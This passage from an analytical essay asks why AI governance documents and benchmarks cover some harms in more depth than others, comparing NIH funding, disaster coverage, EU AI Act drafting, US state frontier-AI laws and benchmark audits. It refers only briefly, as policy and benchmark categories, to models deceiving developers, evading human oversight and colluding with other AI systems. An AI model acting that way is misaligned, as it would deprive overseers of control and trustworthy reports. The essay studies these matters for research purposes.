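Medicine allows a more exact comparison because statisticians already measure the damage from each disease. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on research into 29 conditions in 1996 with six measures of their burden. One was the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to death or illness.

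How closely funding tracked the burden of disease depended heavily on the measure. Funding had no significant relation to the number of new cases, existing cases or days in the hospital. Its correlation was 0.40 with deaths, 0.42 with years of life lost and 0.62 with disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). DALYs therefore account for about 38 percent of the variation in funding (0.62²), and deaths for 16 percent. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding whether Gross and colleagues predicted funding from deaths, years of life lost or DALYs. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), conditions around birth and peptic ulcers received relatively little.

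Such a gap can be reasonable. By the late 1990s doctors could cure most ulcers with antibiotics, so more research was less useful. AIDS research produced knowledge about viruses and the immune system that helped patients with other diseases.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, extended the comparison to 2019 for 27 conditions. They left HIV/AIDS out of their main analysis because its very high funding and low burden distorted the results. In 2019, none of five measures of burden accounted for more than about 5 percent of the variation in funding. Over the whole period, DALYs accounted for the most variation, about 13 percent on average. Carter and Gevorkian describe the 1999 correlations as weak or absent, which is wrong for DALYs. Sampat, Buterbaugh and a colleague, in *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases*, found a strong relation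 between funding and both deaths and hospitalizations. Even for a single agency, changing the list of diseases or the statistic is apparently enough to turn a fair match between funding and burden into almost none. The same caution applies to AI, where there are only 24 subdomains and the severity ratings are much rougher than mortality statistics.

Carter and Gevorkian describe a funding history that resembles Baumgartner and Jones's pattern. Most diseases received similar shares in 2009 and 2019, even where their burden had changed. But in 2016 Congress sharply increased spending on Alzheimer's disease, though its relative burden had not risen. Some researchers responded by adding references to Alzheimer's to grant applications that had little to do with it. Anyone who counts mentions of AI harms should expect similar behavior when a harm becomes fashionable or attracts money.

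### Disaster relief and competing news

Neither of these comparisons can show that attention causes action, since a severe problem may attract both. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) separates the effect of attention from that of severity. It covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. US television networks covered about 10 percent of these disasters in their evening news, and the US government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 percent.

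"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" examined whether disasters received less relief when unrelated events filled the news. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. The Games don't change how much help earthquake victims abroad need, so the likely reason they got less is that television had less time for them.

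The second test used the number of minutes that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. This number rises when there is big news, such as the verdict in the O. J. Simpson murder trial. When it was 2.4 minutes higher over the 40 days after a disaster, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. If coverage was the only link, a rough estimate of its effect is

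fall in relief ÷ fall in coverage = 3/4 = 0.75, or 75 percentage points.

In one of their fuller calculations, which combines both tests, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate the effect at 68 points, with a large standard error of 25. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. Across all disasters, the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points, because some, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, would have brought relief with or without television coverage.

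Coverage also depended on the type and place of a disaster. A drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of making the news. A disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Deaths affected coverage much more than other suffering did. When the number of people injured, homeless or otherwise affected rose tenfold, the chance of relief increased by about ten percentage points, but the chance of coverage by only three.

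More recent data show much the same preference for certain types of disaster. In *Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) analyzed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage of disasters rose strongly with the number of deaths, but earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got more of it than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

### Newspapers and causes of death

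*Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, compared reports of 41 causes of death in two local newspapers, one in Massachusetts and one in Oregon, with mortality statistics. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides.

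The two newspapers were thousands of miles apart and had similar biases, so one editor's taste is unlikely to explain them. The number of deaths they reported from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with people's guesses about how often that cause killed. This may be because newspapers misled their readers, or because editors printed what readers already found gripping.

Newspapers can reasonably leave out another fatal heart attack because their job is to report what is new. That reason doesn't justify leaving familiar harms out of a general risk framework, because the framework's purpose is to list what might go wrong.

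### What to measure attention against

Most of these comparisons use damage to health, or the number of people a disaster affects, as the standard, and people have long disputed whether that is right. Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh.

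When the League members estimated how many people each technology kills in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure, so ignorance of the numbers does not explain the difference. They rated it dangerous because of other qualities, including how much they dreaded it, how little control they had over it and how many people a single accident might kill. Slovic's research found that people also care whether they accepted a risk voluntarily and whether those who bear it share the benefits. On this view, experts who rank risks by annual deaths use a narrower definition of risk than the public does, and the public's concerns deserve weight in policy.

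Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein are more suspicious of public concern. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), they describe how alarm can reinforce itself. People judge a danger partly by how easily examples come to mind. Those with little information take other people's worry as evidence and repeat it, which gives the next person more examples. Doubters keep quiet because they do not want to seem callous. Activists, journalists and politicians can start or speed up this process, and the result may be strong public demand for action against a small risk.

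One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built on a chemical dump. It became a national scandal in 1978, and two years later Congress created the Superfund program to clean up abandoned waste sites. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the evidence of serious harm to residents' health was weak. To protect policy from such cascades, they recommend more expert review, more cost-benefit analysis and better public information about risks.

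The two views lead to opposite judgments of the EPA's priorities. Kuran and Sunstein's argument implies that the agency spent too much on waste sites because of a scare, while radon went on killing people in their homes. Someone who follows Slovic could answer that families near a dump did not choose the risk, that a company profited from it, and that radon is a natural gas that homeowners can reduce. *Unfinished Business* can't settle the disagreement because the team deliberately left out whether people find a risk voluntary, familiar or fair.

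In *Not by Risk Alone*, Shifrin raises a related objection to "risk based budgeting", which would divide public money according to such comparisons. She calls it an attempt to translate traditional political debates over budgets into the language of science. The numbers do leave value judgments unresolved. Morgenstern himself asked whether a low risk of birth defects in future generations matters more than a higher rate of stomach illness now, and said his agency did not know. But officials have to answer such questions when they set a budget, and if they publish a ranking, critics can at least see what it left out.

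Concern that comes from a cascade should leave different evidence from concern that comes from people's values. If a cascade caused the concern, people in two places with the same hazard but different publicity should react very differently, and their concern should fall once they learn the facts. If people object to a hazard because it is unfair or imposed on them, accurate death counts should change their minds much less. Both causes can be present in a single case, since a real injustice also makes a good news story.

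Whether toxic content gets too much attention could depend on the standard used to judge it. The federal documents cover it in the most depth, but it is not among the five harms that experts rated most severe. Kuran and Sunstein would ask whether a few shocking stories produced the rules. Slovic might reply that some content, such as sexual images of children, warrants detailed rules regardless of how the total damage compares with that of a cyberattack. The expert survey's severity scale is broader than the EPA's rankings, but it does not measure dread or consent separately.

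Cascades can also occur among experts, who may take colleagues' repetition of a concern as evidence for it, or hesitate to disagree. Frameworks written by experts could then have the same omissions and still look like independent confirmation of one another.

### Predictions for AI harms

All of these theories predict a loose match between coverage and severity, so finding one does not favor any of them. More useful tests involve timing, differences between authors, and harms for which the theories make different predictions.

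If legal precedent drives coverage, harms already defined in older statutes should get detailed measures more often than equally severe harms that are not, and new documents should reuse the older wording. Privacy's below-median depth of coverage in the federal counts already fits poorly with a simple version of this idea.

If measurability drives attention, a harm should get detailed treatment once a usable test for it exists, as EPA spending followed data. Environmental harm is a good case to check because companies can meter the electricity and water a data center uses. Federal documents hardly ever cover this harm in detail, so being easy to measure is evidently not sufficient. It might still be necessary, in which case harms that nobody can test for should almost never be covered in depth.

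If institutional incentives explain why some harms are neglected, a document should cover a harm less when its sponsor would bear the cost of a remedy. Testing this requires comparing how different authors treat the same harm. The best evidence that someone deliberately kept a harm off the agenda would be a comment or early draft that raised it before the final text left it out. If companies, their critics and uninvolved academics all omit a harm equally often, incentives are a poor explanation.

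If author communities influence which harms get covered, papers that list the same harms should cite one another and share authors. Carpenter's work suggests that coverage will rise when a central group takes up a harm, which may be years after the first paper about it. Multi-agent risks, which gained a subdomain when Hammond and colleagues' report entered the Repository, are a possible example. If researchers with no ties to one another list the same harms at the same rates, the harms themselves are a more likely explanation than author communities.

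Agenda-setting research also predicts that coverage should stay nearly flat and then jump after a dramatic event, even when expert estimates of severity have barely changed. Where space is short, a new harm should also displace an old one. Eisensee and Strömberg's method would test this displacement well, because an election or war unrelated to AI should reduce attention to borderline AI harms while hardly affecting the most prominent ones.

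## Evidence on legal precedent from statutes and their drafting

According to the legal-precedent hypothesis, a harm enters AI rules easily when existing law specifies the injury, the victim, the responsible party and a remedy. A drafter can then cite the older law or adapt its wording. If any of the four is missing, someone has to invent it and persuade legislators to accept it. Drafting histories show which harms the drafters considered, which ones they removed and sometimes why.

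### How older statutes become AI provisions

EU discrimination law defines all four elements. The injury is worse treatment because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnicity, and the victim is the person treated worse. The responsible party is usually an employer or a seller of services, and the remedy is a claim in court.

Legal claims normally come after someone has suffered, while AI regulators want to act before a system goes on sale. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the 2021 text that became the AI Act, therefore adds requirements for the design of AI systems and the quality of their data. Under the Act, a company that builds a high-risk system must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination already prohibited under EU law. The Act relies on that older law to define the injury, but adds the duty to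 test and makes the builder a responsible party.

The drafters then had to deal with another old law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the EU's main privacy law. It restricts the use of sensitive data that companies need to check for bias, but allows exceptions for a "substantial public interest". The EU relied on this exception in 2026 when it widened permission to use such data, and it requires companies to delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

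The AI Act needed less new text on privacy because it leaves the GDPR in force. Some organizations that use high-risk systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights, but the 2026 text lets them reuse parts of the impact assessment that the GDPR requires. Precedent therefore led to new duties on discrimination but mostly to cross-references on privacy. A likely reason is that the GDPR already sets out what companies must do in advance, while discrimination law has much less on how to build a system.

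The most direct borrowing from existing law is in the 2026 bans on AI-generated sexual material. For child sexual abuse material, the amendments refer to definitions in a 2011 directive. For non-consensual sexual images of real people, the drafters wrote their own definition, with a long explanatory passage on which body parts count, how realistic an image must be and how to treat medical images. Having less existing law to borrow from made the second ban longer, but it still entered the Act at the same time as the first.

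Precedent also can't explain the timing of these bans, because the 2011 definitions were available throughout the drafting of the original Act. According to the amendments, the change resulted from the spread of "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people.

### Product-safety law and the AI Act

The AI Act as a whole follows the pattern of product-safety law. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) trace much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision setting a common framework for product regulation. The main enforcers, market surveillance authorities, come from the same body of law. For AI in machinery, medical devices and toys, the European Commission planned to add the AI requirements to the safety checks these products already undergo.

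Part of the reason is that the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The Commission relied mainly on an article that permits common rules for the internal market, and it also used an article on personal data for a few provisions on biometric identification by the police. Drafters could easily fit unsafe products and misuse of data under these articles, but a rule about who should share in the profits from AI would have been much harder to justify.

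In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights, two legal traditions with different structures. They argue that the combination can fail if it ignores those differences. One problem they examine is institutional path dependence, in which institutions built for an earlier purpose constrain what later laws can do.

The proposal's two bans on manipulation illustrate the constraint. One covered subliminal techniques and the other systems that exploit people's age or disability. The Commission's examples in briefings were an inaudible sound that keeps truck drivers at the wheel for too long and a talking doll that coaxes a child into dangerous games. Both bans resembled the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a 2005 consumer law against practices that distort what people buy. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the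 bans added little to that law.

They found that the bans missed several other harms. The bans applied only to systems likely to cause physical or psychological harm to an individual, so they could miss harm that builds up without any single event being serious enough to count. Critics often raise this concern about apps designed to hold children's attention. The bans also left out harms that arise from users' behavior toward one another, such as discriminatory ratings on dating apps.

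This is fairly good evidence for the hypothesis, because the drafters covered a harm that consumer law already addressed and left out related harms that did not fit its pattern. But they could have followed a different pattern. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that laws on partner violence increasingly consider a course of behavior as well as separate assaults. Precedent for cumulative harm existed, but in a field that product regulators had little reason to consult. (Legislators changed the proposal before adopting the Act in 2024, so these criticisms do not all apply to the final text.)

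### How the EU's list of systemic risks changed

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a better test because its drafts treat the same harm differently. The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, pose "systemic risk". The voluntary Code describes one way to meet those duties. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote it over about nine months, with comments from companies and campaigners.

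*EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists the six systemic risks in the first draft, from November 2024: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved automated AI research under loss of human oversight, leaving five risks on the main list. It also narrowed discrimination to "large-scale, illegal discrimination". By using the word "illegal", the drafters relied on existing law to settle which unequal treatment was wrong, as the hypothesis predicts. But the third draft, from March 2025, dropped discrimination from the main list. The table compares the second draft with the final text, the European Commission's *Code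 of Practice for GPAI* (2025), published that July.

| Harm | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control or oversight | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Example to consider |
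| Privacy | Additional risk to consider | Example to consider |
| Environment and non-human welfare | Additional risk to consider | Example to consider |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Example to consider |

Companies that sign the Code must always treat the four mandatory harms as systemic risks. For the others, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to draw on the examples to list risks that its model might pose, analyze them and decide which are systemic. These harms are therefore not entirely optional, but if the company reasonably concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination, the chapter requires no further analysis of that harm.

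According to the European Commission's second draft, the experts chose risks by considering whether a risk was specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and whether it could develop quickly, set off other harms or be impossible to reverse. They also used three practical criteria: whether major international frameworks recognized the risk, whether companies could assess it, and whether existing work had shown how to assess at least parts of it. None of the criteria concerns whether older law already defines the harm. The first practical criterion is also partly circular, because including a risk on earlier lists becomes a reason to include it on the next one.

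*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, attributes the later demotion of discrimination to a narrow reading of the AI Act. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Read strictly, this definition might exclude discrimination, because a simple program that filters job applications can discriminate too. The group objects that the Act's explanatory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk.

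The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they faced "challenging legal constraints". They also urged the Commission to apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Both remarks are consistent with the Center's explanation, though neither mentions discrimination. Companies and campaigners also lobbied over the drafts, so the wording of the Act may be only part of the explanation.

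This evidence counts against the simple version of the hypothesis. Discrimination lost its place despite having one of the most developed bodies of law of any harm on the list, while loss of control stayed even though there is almost no law on it. Law still affected the outcome, but through the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which limits what the Code covers.

A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), warned that after the change, outside assessors would examine only the risks that companies had identified themselves. Companies could also refuse to tell developers who build on their models about optional risks the companies had not selected. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, an example policy for an imaginary AI company, draws mainly on the third draft. The framework's summary of known unacceptable risks lists only the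 four mandatory ones, so a company that copied it would start with no entry for discrimination or privacy.

### Catastrophic harms in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act date from 2025, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. All three define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving:

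- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder, assault, extortion or theft, that a model carries out without human supervision;
- a model that evades its developer's control.

Much of this comes from older law. Courts have long dealt with death, injury and damage to property, and criminal law already defines murder and theft. The drafters mainly had to add that the "offender" might be a machine acting unsupervised. The list also includes a model evading control, although criminal law has no similar counterpart.

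The definition also leaves out harms with plenty of precedent. A hiring system that illegally rejected 100,000 applicants because of their race would probably not qualify, since it would cause no deaths or property damage. A leak of millions of medical records might not qualify either. The single-incident requirement excludes a gradual decline in the quality of jobs. The laws' purpose of preventing catastrophes therefore did more than precedent to determine which harms they include, although precedent supplied wording for many of those harms.

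The events that companies must report are somewhat broader. In Illinois, they include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and harm from a catastrophic risk. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that they also include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model to evade its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. California's law uses the same four categories. A developer in either state may have to report deception that has not yet hurt anyone, but has no duty under these provisions to report ordinary discrimination, however many people it affects.

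Illinois's SB 315 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares this arrangement to state data breach laws, which also set short deadlines and specify what a notice must contain. Under SB 315, a model's behavior triggers the duty to report, rather than the loss of personal data. Legislators can therefore reuse a procedure from privacy law for a harm that privacy law was not written to address, so the lack of direct precedent for the harm is less of an obstacle.

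AI laws also become precedents for one another. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators modeled the Illinois bill on the California and New York laws, and that it passed the state House unanimously. It is more accurate to say that one definition spread to three states, along with its omissions, than that three states separately chose to treat weapons and loss of control as catastrophic.

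### The "regulatory template" interpretation

Hung and colleagues suggest a general version of the hypothesis, that harms with an established regulatory category get more operational detail. They add that risks without "such a template", including multi-agent risks, remain vague, and that gaps tend to appear where harms are indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible.

This is an interpretation of the counts, since Hung and colleagues did not classify the 24 subdomains by whether a template existed and then compare the two groups. Privacy and system security have below-median depth, which counts against the interpretation, though discrimination fits it better. The researchers also describe documents that direct an agency to draw up a plan for managing security flaws but give no criteria for judging the plan, so a familiar category evidently did not produce detail in those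 cases.

They also suggest that officials may write little about a risk to avoid overlap with existing rules, so established law could explain either a missing provision or a detailed one. In a fair test, people who had not seen the coverage figures would judge whether existing law supplied each of the four elements for each harm. Their judgments could then be used to predict which harms get detailed provisions, and wrong predictions would count against the hypothesis.

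### Copyright, the environment and AI welfare

Copyright law at first looks like a counterexample because it is old, detailed and valuable to powerful industries, yet only 16 federal documents mention the devaluation of human work and creativity, and none covers it well.

Copyright has received substantial attention in AI rules. The third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had 16 commitments on safety and security for the most advanced models and only two that applied to every provider of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. One of those two was on copyright. It was meant to help companies meet copyright duties that the AI Act already imposed, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*.

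Under the European Commission's second draft, companies would have to document how they prevent a model from reproducing works it was trained on, prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service, and name a contact for copyright holders. Copyright holders could complain electronically about unauthorized use of "their specific works" in training. These measures cover all four elements: the injury is the unauthorized use of a work, the victim is its owner, the responsible party is the model's provider, and the complaint procedure is at least the start of a remedy.

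Devaluation of creative work is a different injury from copying. An illustrator may lose most of her commissions because clients now use an image generator, even if none of its pictures copies hers. She may have no claim, because copyright protects particular works and not a style or a livelihood. Whether the law recognizes the particular injury therefore predicts coverage better than the age or extent of the body of law. On this reading, copyright supports the hypothesis, since drafters wrote detailed rules for copying, which existing law defines as an injury, and very few for devaluation, which it does not.

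The federal figures are weaker evidence for this than the Code. The coders used a definition of devaluation that refers to "reproduction of human innovation or creativity", which may or may not include copying a protected work. The Repository has no separate subdomain for copyright, and its definition of privacy harm includes the loss of confidential intellectual property, so the coders may have counted some documents about copyright under another harm or under none.

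Environmental harm is harder for the hypothesis to explain. Pollution law has specified injuries, polluters and penalties for decades, yet only two federal documents set out detailed measures against AI's environmental harm, and the EU Code mentions the environment only as an example to consider. A defender could argue that pollution law holds the operators of power plants and factories responsible, not the developer whose model uses the electricity. But discrimination law traditionally focused on employers and sellers, and the drafters of the AI Act still required the builders of AI systems to look for bias. They could have made builders responsible for energy use in a similar way. Precedent was available for both harms, so something else must explain why the results were so different.

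None of the 684 federal documents mentions the welfare of AI systems. This fits the legal precedent hypothesis well, because AI systems have no legal standing, so no court would recognize one as a victim or hear a claim on its behalf. But it doesn't favor that hypothesis over the other explanations, which predict the same absence. There is no accepted test for suffering in an AI system, few organizations would gain from raising the subject, and few researchers study it.

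Animals are a more informative comparison. Like AI systems, they cannot sue, but many countries have laws that define cruelty, hold owners responsible and set penalties. If precedent determined which harms get attention, AI rules should cover harm to animals much more thoroughly than harm to AI systems. The EU Code mentions only "non-human welfare", which it includes among the examples without saying whose welfare it means. This suggests that existing law is not enough if the people writing AI rules don't think of the harm as part of their subject.

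### Does general law already cover these harms?

The main alternative to the hypothesis is that AI rules omit some harms because general law already covers them adequately. The AI Act's drafters sometimes had this in mind. The European Commission justified its requirements for high-risk systems as necessary for risks "not covered by other existing legal frameworks", left competition law in place, and assigned enforcement in banks to financial supervisors. The European Union's 2026 amendments also treat some high-risk systems as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements if they comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products.

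On this view, covering a harm only briefly in AI rules is a sensible way to avoid duplicating existing duties. This may be the case for concentrated power and banking.

But a law can apply to a harm and still leave victims without a remedy. In 2025 the Commission planned to withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have set common rules for people seeking compensation. Euronews (2025) reported that some people thought consumers could rely on the Product Liability Directive, but also quoted the objection that the directive covers only defective products and material damage. A person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system may have suffered neither. BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed*, a statement by a European consumer organization, makes a similar complaint about product-safety law. It argued that leaving AI in some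 products to those laws would leave AI-specific risks without rules. (The adopted amendments require equivalent protection before any such exemption.)

Lawmakers also add AI rules where general law already applies, as they did with the bans on manipulation and on child sexual abuse material. They don't consistently avoid duplication, so that aim can't be assumed to explain every harm the AI rules leave out.

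Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing places where general law differs. If precedent drives coverage, AI rules should cover a harm more where general law on it is strong, whereas if general law makes AI rules unnecessary, they should cover it less. Privacy would be a good case, because the EU has the GDPR and the United States has no comparable federal statute. Researchers would need to code AI-specific documents from both in the same way and allow for differences in the documents' purposes.

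Court and enforcement records could also help show whether general law is sufficient. If it is, people harmed by AI systems should be winning claims, or regulators should be penalizing the companies responsible, without relying on AI-specific rules. Repeated failures for the same reason would suggest a gap in the law. For example, claimants might be unable to find out that a company used AI, or to prove that the system caused their loss. A lack of cases would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the law deters harm or that victims never learn they were harmed.

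Drafting records are the most direct evidence of drafters' motives. If drafters leave out a harm because other law covers it, they should be able to name that law, as the Commission did for competition. The Center for Democracy & Technology instead attributes the demotion of discrimination to a narrow reading of systemic risk. No other law covers AI welfare, so coverage by other law cannot explain why that harm is left out, even if it explains other omissions.

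## Evidence on measurability from audits of AI tests

A company can easily manage a harm that it can score on a single model before release. It runs the test, compares the score with the previous model's, and delays the release if the score is too bad. A regulator can ask to see the score too. Neither has such an obvious moment to act on a harm that builds up over years as many people use many systems. According to the measurability hypothesis, this difference explains why frameworks list and manage the harms that have scores and neglect those that don't.

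### Hagendorff's argument about technical fixes

Hagendorff (2019) gave an early version of the idea in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which compared 21 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics were those for which engineers had developed, or could develop, technical fixes. Google, Microsoft and Facebook, for example, already offered software for finding and reducing bias. Only one set of guidelines discussed less visible harms such as energy use and low-paid data labeling.

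The rest of the comparison fits less well. Hagendorff counts the common good, sustainability and well-being as one topic, and it appeared in 15 guidelines, as many as safety and cybersecurity, although nobody has a formula for the common good. Only two of the guidelines contained any technical explanation, so most of the writers evidently listed problems without working out how to fix them. Measuring a problem is also different from fixing it, since a company can meter its electricity without having any way to use less.

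A framework can list a harm without having a test for it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification designed for auditors, notes that the AI Risk Repository does not try to show how to measure the risks it lists. Measurability therefore probably affects which harms are covered in detail more than which are mentioned. It probably matters most in documents that require a harm to be measurable before including it, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does.

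### What widely used benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare models. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked six benchmarks against the EU's Code of Practice. The Code names four risks that companies must assess, along with 13 capabilities and 9 "propensities" (behavioral tendencies) that they should consider when doing so.

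The team searched public documents from five leading developers for the benchmarks they used. It excluded tests of pure coding or mathematical skill, chose five of the others, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Together the six contain 194,955 questions. Experts labeled 597 of these by hand, and the team had three language models label the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then used it to classify the whole collection.

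| Category in the Code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact ("hallucination") | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
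| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Failing to coordinate, or conflicting, with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because a question can belong to several categories.

The large numbers make testing for these problems look more extensive than it was. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, because the classification treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. A single benchmark, BBQ, supplies 96 percent of the bias questions.

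The zeros also need careful interpretation because they cover only six benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic also used a biosecurity test outside those six, from the organization SecureBio. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also arrange specialized evaluations with outside groups, often confidentially.

These results fit the measurability hypothesis badly. Three of the Code's four mandatory risks had hardly any questions, even when the team counted every category that might contribute to them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks had 1.7 percent, cyberattacks 0.8 percent and loss of control 0.4 percent. Discrimination had more than 56,000 questions, but the drafters demoted it. If the supply of ready-made questions had decided which risks were mandatory, discrimination would have been one of the most likely to be mandatory. However, the number of questions is only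 a rough guide to measurability, since a few hundred good ones may be enough to test for a harm.

### Reviews of safety tests

Older reviews support the hypothesis better. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided tests into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For dangerous biological information, a capability test checks whether a model will produce it, a human interaction test might examine how hard it is for people to use, and a systemic impact test might model how the resulting hazards would spread. Of the tests they collected, 85.6 percent concerned capability, 9.1 percent human interaction and 5.3 percent systemic impact, according to a summary by Weidinger and Isaac (2023), *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*.

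Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, extended the review to more than 200 tests published by December 2023. They found especially few tests for malicious use, loss of human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. They suggest that developers favor automated benchmarks because they know them well, and that outside researchers can usually send questions to a company's model but can't inspect its training data. Both reasons concern what is convenient to test rather than how bad the harm is.

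The imbalance remained in 2026. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only for known problems that their designers had specified. Two could reveal unforeseen problems. Most benchmarks (166) relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

A good score can therefore say little about damage. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for how often people make each kind of request:

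adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

In an example from Yu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1 percent of test requests for hateful content and 84.8 percent for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, 0.14 percent of requests were for hateful content and 5.93 percent for sexual content. Multiplying the share of test requests the model did not refuse by the share of real requests gives 0.049 × 0.0014, or about 7 in 100,000 requests, for hateful content and 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 900 in 100,000, for sexual content. (Yu and colleagues print a lower figure for sexual content that does not follow from their formula.) These adjusted frequencies differ by a factor of about 130, although the refusal rates look fairly similar. The adjusted figures still leave out how much harm each answer does.

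### How biased output becomes a score

Weidinger and colleagues describe testing as four steps: choose a harm, turn it into something observable, measure that, and judge the result. Bias goes through these steps easily. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 short stories in which a man and a woman apply for an engineering job, and asks a model who got it. The stories never reveal the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. If it names someone in 200 stories, and names the man in 150 of those, a simple score is

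150/200 = 75 percent,

where 50 percent would mean no lean toward either sex. A computer can mark the answers in minutes, and the tester can give the same stories to the next model. BBQ works on a similar principle, with ambiguous situations that bring out stereotypes about nine characteristics. Somebody still has to decide whether 75 percent is acceptable, and the score does not reveal whether any employer uses the model or any applicant loses a job.

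Using tests that are easy to score can also narrow what people mean by a harm. Rauh and colleagues describe this happening with Winogender and WinoBias, two tests from 2018. Researchers built them to study bias in one task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. Developers later reused them to assess bias in general, and OpenAI took a similar approach with its image generator DALL-E 2. Of the 95 tests of stereotyping and toxic content in their review, 23 percent measured bias by linking two genders with occupations. Several others covered only gender or skin color, leaving out traits such as age, disability and religion. Measurability may therefore influence which part of a harm gets attention as much as it influences whether the harm gets attention at all.

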